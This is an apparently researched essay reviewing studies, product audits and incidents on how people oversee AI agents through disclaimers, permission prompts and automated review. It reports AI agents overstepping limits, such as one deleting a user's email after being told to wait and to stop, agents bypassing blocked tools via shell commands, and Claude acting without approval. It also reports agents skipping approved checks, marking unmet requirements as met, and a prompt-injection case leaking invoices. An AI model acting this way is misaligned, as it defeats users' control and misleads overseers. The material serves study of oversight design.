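The role an AI is given can also change its answers. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 radiology reports and asked whether each showed a blood clot in the lungs. In one version, the prompt gave a doctor's supposed conclusion and asked for a second opinion. On six reports, GPT-4o agreed with the doctor whether the prompt said the doctor had found a clot or had not. Its agreement in those cases would have given the doctor no independent confirmation. Six reports is a small share, and no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how roles affect users.

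In one experiment, Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI devil's advocate. It could improve a group's decisions when it argued against another AI's recommendation, but had little effect when it argued against the majority of the group. People tended to treat the devil's advocate as a person, and the researchers think this made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared AI advice that stated the answer with advice that only implied it. For instance, when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the AI set out the calculation but left the last step to them. Implying the answer made people better at keeping their own estimate when the AI's was worse, but it took longer, and some people ignored good advice instead of finishing the calculation.

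The 2022 experiment on mental health emergencies, in which a biased AI swayed people only when it recommended an action, comes closest to testing how wording that suggests differs in effect from wording that directs. But all these experiments changed the content of the advice along with the AI's role. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to keep the advice and its stated confidence the same, vary only whether the interface calls the AI an adviser, a colleague or the decision-maker, and count how often people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Chappidi and colleagues found few systematic comparisons of different roles on the same decision, and they call for user studies. For now, designers who label an AI "your adviser" to keep users in charge are relying mostly on intuition.

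### Whether disclaimers change decisions

Many chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which is meant to keep people in charge by reminding them to use their own judgement. To test whether it works, researchers have to measure what people do as well as how much they say they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

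Bo and colleagues found the best evidence in favour of disclaimers. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the contents of two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because "I may not have complete information about your context". The researchers measured how well people chose when to follow the AI:

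appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only one of three designs that significantly raised the ratio. Highlighting uncertain words and implying the answer both made people reject more bad advice, but also seemed to make them reject more good advice. With the jars, the disclaimer made people move less towards the AI's estimate but didn't make them better at judging when to move towards it.

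The difference is likely because people can act on "verify this" when everything they need is on the page, as in a logic puzzle, but can't count the hidden beans in a photograph. The benefit was limited, since final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Each person saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it.

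Other experiments found clearer effects on trust than on decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they'd had, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but didn't significantly change how right they believed they were or how willing they were to make amends.

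The contrast is less sharp than the title implies. The explicit warnings lowered the trust measures by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 to 0.09. The margin of error on that belief includes both zero and a drop of about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting, so the warnings may have had a small effect on judgement or none. The warnings did not change people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that flattery works through this feeling. They recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side.

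*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer with evidence from scientific papers. Its users trusted the AI less but didn't rely on it significantly less, although with 26 participants the study could easily have missed a modest change. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people gave paragraphs of advice an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 across the disclaimer conditions. They differed widely in how much they thought the disclaimers had influenced them.

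Longer warnings lower trust further, but they don't necessarily help people decide when to use the AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people sample health conversations with ChatGPT. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The others first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards specific to health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how language models produce such errors made no significant difference.

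The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use AI for health questions (3.85 out of 5, against 3.97 with the disclaimer alone). The effect varied with how well people already understood AI, and those who understood it better became more confident after reading the cards. With the one-line disclaimer alone, the people who understood AI least were the most trusting and the most confident, so some loss of confidence among them could be an improvement. The experiment didn't record any decisions, so it can't show whether it would be. It also had no group without a disclaimer, so it didn't test whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

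The cards did shift people's preferences on some subjects. People became less inclined to choose AI over a web search for medical questions and for help living with a disability or illness. For emotional companionship, they preferred AI regardless of what they had read.

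## Experiments on asking permission before acting

A permission request ought to protect people better than a general disclaimer that an AI can be wrong, because people see the particular action and must answer before the AI takes it. Researchers can test this by including actions that people should refuse and counting the refusals.

### Pilots and the autopilot's proposals

Aviation researchers ran such tests long before there were AI agents. They use "management by consent" to describe a system that proposes actions and needs the operator's consent to carry them out, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while following instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction combined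 incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The study also varied the time pressure and the design of the display.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss the fault when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system, combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

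Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why people overlook the extra actions. Pilots in automated cockpits tend to check the instruments that would confirm what they expect, instead of scanning all of them. In some flight computers, for example, changing the landing runway deletes the altitude restrictions already entered, and pilots who don't expect the deletion don't look for it. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

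A homeowner could make the same mistake with the mortgage assistant. After approving "request quotes from three lenders", they would probably check that three quotes arrived, but not whether the assistant had also agreed to a credit check.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than an autopilot does. A much larger trial, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested what happens when almost all the requests are harmless. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

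Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers were also poor at catching the reviewer's mistakes. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it let through.

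People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. The value of asking depends on *d*, the chance of catching a bad action, and people's block rates give rough estimates of it. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline, because testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been those who worked fastest and read least from the start.

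The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a week's work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making its own reviewer the default. These reservations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, at least for commands as plainly dangerous as these. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

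### Approving each action, automated review and standing rules

Most people who use agents won't be programmers, and the actions they should refuse may look ordinary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

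One group approved or refused every action. In the automated-review group, a language model had cleared eight actions in advance, and people decided on the other ten. People in the standing-rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

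| | Approving each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules produced about 40% fewer prompts than approving each action, but did not reliably save time over the short session.

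The rules themselves let through few unwanted actions, because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left each decision to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under this design, people had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. "Never" rules blocked another 31 without prompting anyone. In the private-information category, both of the day's actions went beyond the request, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything the person had asked for. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, although they couldn't have known which actions would come up.

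This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. When a prompt for an unwanted action appeared, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked to approve every action. Some of that gap could be a selection effect, because anyone with a "never" rule saw no prompts for that category, which may have left more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of all unwanted actions in this group ran, even when the total includes those that "never" rules blocked. People who had just written rules may have assumed that anything the assistant proposed already fitted them, though the experiment can't test this.

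The group assignment also has a weakness, because Yan assigned people at random at first but then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. The gap was similar among those assigned at random, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

"Unwanted" here means outside the assigned task, and a user may welcome something they didn't ask for. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, which seems reasonable. Other approvals are harder to interpret. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they felt about examples of such actions. People in the standing-rules group were later prompted 56 times about an action matching an example they had answered "never" to, and they approved it 24 times. They may have reconsidered with the details in front of them, or they may have clicked without thinking. The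 approval is weak evidence of authorship unless they reconsidered. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them.

Automated review did much worse in Yan's study than in Anthropic's coding trial, where the reviewer blocked actions itself, because Yan's study left that decision to people. The language model flagged all seven unwanted actions in the simulated day, but people approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. An automated reviewer that can't tell what its user wants has good reason to ask, but asking protects the user only if the user's answer is better than the reviewer's own guess.

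### What a person needs in order to refuse

A prompt protects people only if they can tell a bad action from a good one when the prompt appears. The pilots lacked the information to do this because the system gave poor feedback about what it was going to do. The testers had the dangerous command on the screen, but most had probably stopped reading closely. The people supervising the simulated day could read a plain description of each action, but the description left out whether the action was part of the task, and several of the extra actions sounded helpful.

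People may not notice when they are in this position. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes faulty. They readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

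The same experiment suggests that people don't stay alert for long after seeing a failure. They caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

Supervision can help when people have something specific to watch for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used web pages designed to manipulate visitors, doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. A later paper, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reports that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

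### Prompts that show the consequence

Hossain and colleagues then tested whether a better permission prompt makes bad actions easier to recognise. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

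Eighty volunteers were each assigned one of four versions of a permission prompt and given 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The plainest version briefly described the action, and a second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The log version also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order. The consequence version contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones in a statement above the buttons, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The user still had to judge whether that broke the instruction.

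| | Short description | Exact details | Instruction and log | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved unsafe requests | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Approved legitimate requests | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference from the log was a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Stating the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

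The safer prompts also led people to refuse slightly more legitimate requests, which matters more when unsafe ones are rare. If one request in 100 were unsafe and people responded at the rates in the table, switching from the short description to the consequence version would lead them to refuse about 19 more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. They would also have to keep spending half a minute reading each prompt through a long run of harmless requests, which the testers in the coding trial evidently did not do.

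The accuracy of a consequence statement depends on the software that writes it. The volunteers saw correct statements, but in a separate test the monitoring software identified 107 of 120 violations. A person relying on its summary would be unlikely to notice the other 13. The same software prevented far more harm when it could block actions itself. With one agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 in 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle clear cases and sending people only those where it lacks evidence, along with a statement of what is missing.

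None of these experiments compared prompts that did and didn't say whether an action could be undone. One of Yan's prompts asked for permission to "permanently delete" an old work timesheet, and between 35% and 59% of people approved it, depending on the design. More might have approved without the word "permanently". For actions that can be reversed, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. That would move the action to level 6 on the old scale, where the system acts unless the user objects, so it would suit tidying a calendar much better than applying for a mortgage.

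### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also ask fewer and better questions by submitting its entire plan for approval before it starts. Users of Claude Code reject plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that they at least read them. But a plan can be wrong and still look sensible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, some of which came with flawed plans. Participants could edit the plan, approve each step as the agent carried it out, do both or do neither. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the study found that involving people in the planning did not give them appropriate trust in the agent.

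In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tried to make a coding agent's plans easier to question. Their software lists the agent's assumptions and marks which ones have evidence, and the developer can reject or comment on each assumption. Sixteen developers planned one feature with this system and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

With the new system, the developers spent 18.0 minutes on review and revision instead of 8.2, and made 83 distinct requests or comments instead of 54. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times instead of 6. They felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, but did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. The plans contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether the developers' greater readiness to approve was justified.

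Showing people what an agent's answer depends on may make them more confident when they accept a wrong one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's finished answers were right, with and without a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 77.1% with the display and 72.9% without, which the researchers don't regard as a meaningful difference. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, including those it had wrongly marked as met. One participant accepted answers because the steps, requirements and assumptions all "make sense to me".

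Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 approved plans and checked whether they followed the developers' own requests. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests in plans made with the new system, but only 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. In most of the failures, the agent skipped a test or check. Someone could therefore approve an ordinary plan because it included a final check that the agent then never ran.

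An agent can also stop for confirmation partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places these stops where they should save the most time, weighing the interruption against the work a user would have to redo if an early error spread. In a test with 48 people, this cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with asking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The model measures an error by the time it takes to fix, so it is better suited to steps that can be redone than to steps like filing a mortgage application, where redoing the work doesn't recover the fee.

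## What usage records and product audits show about approvals

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which actions are bad, but the people approving them have their own files at stake. Anthropic has published several sets of records from Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to require approval by default before running commands or changing files.

### What a 97% approval rate can prove

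In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic suspects that many people click "approve" by reflex. That is probably right, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. In the earlier notation, where *p* is the share of actions that are bad, *d* the share of those the user catches and *f* the share of good ones refused:

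refusal rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 1% of proposed actions are bad, and three very different users each refuse 3% of requests. The last column uses the same illustrative costs as before: $1,000 for a bad action, $20 for a wrongly refused good one and $0.50 for each interruption.

| User | Bad actions caught (*d*) | Good actions refused (*f*) | Net value per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, a little overcautious | 100% | 2.0% | $9.10 |
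| Refuses at random | 3% | 3.0% | −$0.79 |
| Refuses only harmless actions | 0% | 3.0% | −$1.10 |

Telling these users apart requires knowing which actions were bad. In the coding trial, most testers approved a planted command that was known to be dangerous, so the trial is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% figure.

The settings people choose also suggest fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People still approved nearly all the remaining prompts, which should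 be the ones most worth reading if the rules mostly cover routine commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported a 93% approval rate in March. The rise to 97% could mean people were paying less attention, but the product and its users were also changing quickly.

Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and a plan for a whole task contains more to disagree with than a single command. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people pay 13 times as much attention to plans, though they probably read them more carefully.

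### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before the company changed the default, examined how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

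Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This makes sense, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt it. The Decoder's coverage was more sceptical, with a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the records can't show whether they were watching then.

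People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were mostly steering the work, so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous action.

Experience may not cause the change. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that everyone started with approvals switched on, so some of the shift may just be people changing that setting. Those who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. Software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. Watching may work less well in a field where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

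Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague request. Only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. Asking people what they want can give them more authorship of the work than another yes-or-no question, since their answers change it. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and Claude itself sorted the pauses into these categories.

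Anthropic argues from these results that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company benefits from fewer interruptions in its product. Still, a law that required people to approve every action couldn't ensure that they considered each one before clicking.

### Comparing harm under manual and automated review

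In auto mode, Claude Code sends actions to an automated reviewer instead of asking the user. To compare automated review with user approval in real use, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live company database.

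Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the software flagged auto-mode sessions more readily, the overall risk could be the other way round. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions:

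- **Manual approval:** 0.001 × 6.3% = 6.3 serious cases per 100,000 sessions
- **Auto mode:** 0.003 × 2.4% = 7.2 serious cases per 100,000 sessions

Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, so readers can't do this calculation with real numbers.

People had also chosen which system to use. In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for the work where a mistake scores 7 or more, which would make manual approval look worse even if the prompts worked well. The bias could also go the other way if people in auto mode gave Claude longer tasks with more chances to do damage. Anthropic could settle the matter by randomly assigning willing users to one system or the other.

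The comparison shows that manual approval does not always prevent serious harm. A person can approve an action they never asked for, and the approval log will record it as their decision.

### What 290 reports of damaged files have in common

Reports of problems can show how approvals fail, but not how often. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) In 158 of the reports, harm had occurred. The rest described attacks that had been demonstrated or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused damage.

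The user's review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Some reports belong to both groups, and Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret eventually switch them off.

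Denying an agent permission doesn't always stop it either. In 77 reports, an agent could use a shell command to get around a restriction on its built-in tools. For example, if the user blocked its file-reading tool, it could print the same file from the shell. The software around the model contributed to the problems in 218 reports and the model itself in 168, so careless users are only part of the cause.

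The reports can't show how risky it is to switch prompts off. The 80 automatic approvals are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. This similarity doesn't show that prompts make no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and people report only the damage they notice.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases involved some permanent loss. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose that the computer's file system hold an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed them. The user then sees which files changed instead of predicting this from a command. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents using this system noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. People may also skim a long list of changes, but they have to review it only once,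 and they can still undo any damage they find.

This doesn't help with actions that reach the outside world. Nobody can make a leaked password secret again, so the system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. A mortgage assistant could likewise fill in an application and hold it for review, but the owner can't take it back once the lender has received it.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's mail

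In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete in another inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it continued.

In a post quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone. I had to run to my Mac ..." This is her own account, though Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she also posted screenshots of her messages telling the agent to stop. Sources differ on how much mail she lost. Ahmed quotes a speaker who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that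 it tried to delete emails.

Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to compact its context, shortening the earlier conversation to make room for more. In doing so, the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make, because users can't tell from a successful trial on a small inbox that the agent will lose the instruction in a large one.

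Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, and 38 in which the agent ignored one. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its context.

A safer design keeps the permission outside the conversation, in software that blocks the delete command until the user approves it. Software should likewise enforce a mortgage assistant's promise not to file without a "yes" by locking the filing tool until the user gives one. Yue also needed a stop button that worked from her phone and didn't depend on the agent obeying a message.

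### How proposals and products handle permissions

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. They divide the work of a permission system into three steps, each of which can fail separately:

1. **Specifying the rule.** The user says what the agent may do. Six proposals accepted ordinary language and five offered fixed choices, such as "always", "once" or "never". Another five gave users no way to state a rule.
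2. **Deriving a rule the system can check.** Nine proposals used the user's rule exactly as given. Seven had an AI predict the rule from the user's request or other context.
3. **Enforcing it.** Twelve used ordinary software with no AI involved, so the same action always got the same result. Others relied on a model's judgement, and three asked the user to decide as the agent worked.

If a homeowner tells the mortgage assistant never to share the family's income, the system might derive a rule that covers payslips but omits tax returns, or it might derive the right rule and fail to enforce it. Yue specified her rule clearly, but its enforcement depended entirely on the agent's compliance.

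Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and consistent enforcement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which matters because people often learn what they want only after seeing what an agent does.

The commercial agents did better on changing permissions, but they tended either to ask for approval constantly or to let another model decide with little explanation. Michael and Roesner tested them in May and June 2026 with new accounts, trying each setting in turn.

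| Agent | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | Sometimes acted without asking when set to "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Offered no way to withdraw access to a folder; reopening an old session restored it |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Asked about every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
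| Codex | Had a visible switch for automated review, off by default, but only for a whole session |

In the first case, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but the setting was a false authority signal because it indicated that users made the decision when a model sometimes did. Users couldn't turn this behaviour off without removing Claude's access to the tool.

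These products are closed, so the audit can't explain what happened inside them, and they change often, so some of the faults may be gone. The audit still shows why a company's description of its permission settings needs checking against what the agent does.

### Automated review as the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as an option in March 2026. Since August 14, it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By November 23, it was the default on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026).

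Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier reviews Claude's actions. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to ask the user.

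The case for this default is that most people had already stopped really deciding, and that constant prompts push them to switch off every safeguard at once. The classifier isn't subject to fatigue, and in a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. People can then save their attention for plans and finished work.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% against its latest models without the reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. In a separate exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it.

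The main objection to auto mode is that its classifier can detect danger more easily than consent. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

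Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no model can fully solve this, because some of what it needs to know isn't in the request. A model asked to "find us a better loan" can't tell from those words whether the owners would pay a $300 application fee. They also found that 15 of the 21 products they examined in April asked for approval during a task, and that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They take this as evidence that companies find human judgement more reliable. Anthropic's new default weakens that argument, but not the one about missing information. Wang and colleagues also agree that today's prompts are badly designed and turn users into "OK-button machines".

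Another objection is to making auto mode the default. Vonk (2026) had chosen the mode for himself in June, but notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Those people now rely on Anthropic's judgement of which actions are dangerous and which destinations are trustworthy, though they can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, and organisations can set their own rules. The change shifts the judgement of each action from the user to the classifier, but Anthropic had chosen the old default too, and many users had got around it without thinking much about the consequences.

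In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code outside the user's environment, even when the user asks for it. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This interferes with the user's choice, partly for their own protection, but they can still proceed if they deliberately decide to.

There is less evidence for the October extension, because Anthropic says the data it published in August are specific to Claude Code. A reviewer can often tell from a command that it would destroy files, but whether to accept an invitation or buy a ticket depends much more on what the person wants. The airport ride that the reviewer flagged in Yan's experiment is an example.

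According to Anthropic's documentation as of early December, Claude Code asks once whether most people who had chosen a different default want to switch, and keeps their setting if they decline. If another program runs Claude Code with no mode set and nobody there to answer, Claude Code starts in manual mode and denies any action that needs approval unless a rule already allows it.

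## What users and professionals say in interviews and surveys

Approval logs record what people clicked, but researchers have to ask people what they thought they were agreeing to and whether they minded being asked. The answers are good evidence of what people need, why they act as they do and what they object to, such as a safeguard they find humiliating. They are much weaker evidence that a design improves decisions, because people seldom find out how a decision would have gone without it.

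### How much people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each rated nine scenarios from different areas of life, and the amount of automation they wanted varied widely between areas. Participants wanted more automation if they trusted the AI agent or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make their lives less fulfilling. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. For a mortgage application, that would mean letting the AI fill in the whole form but not send it.

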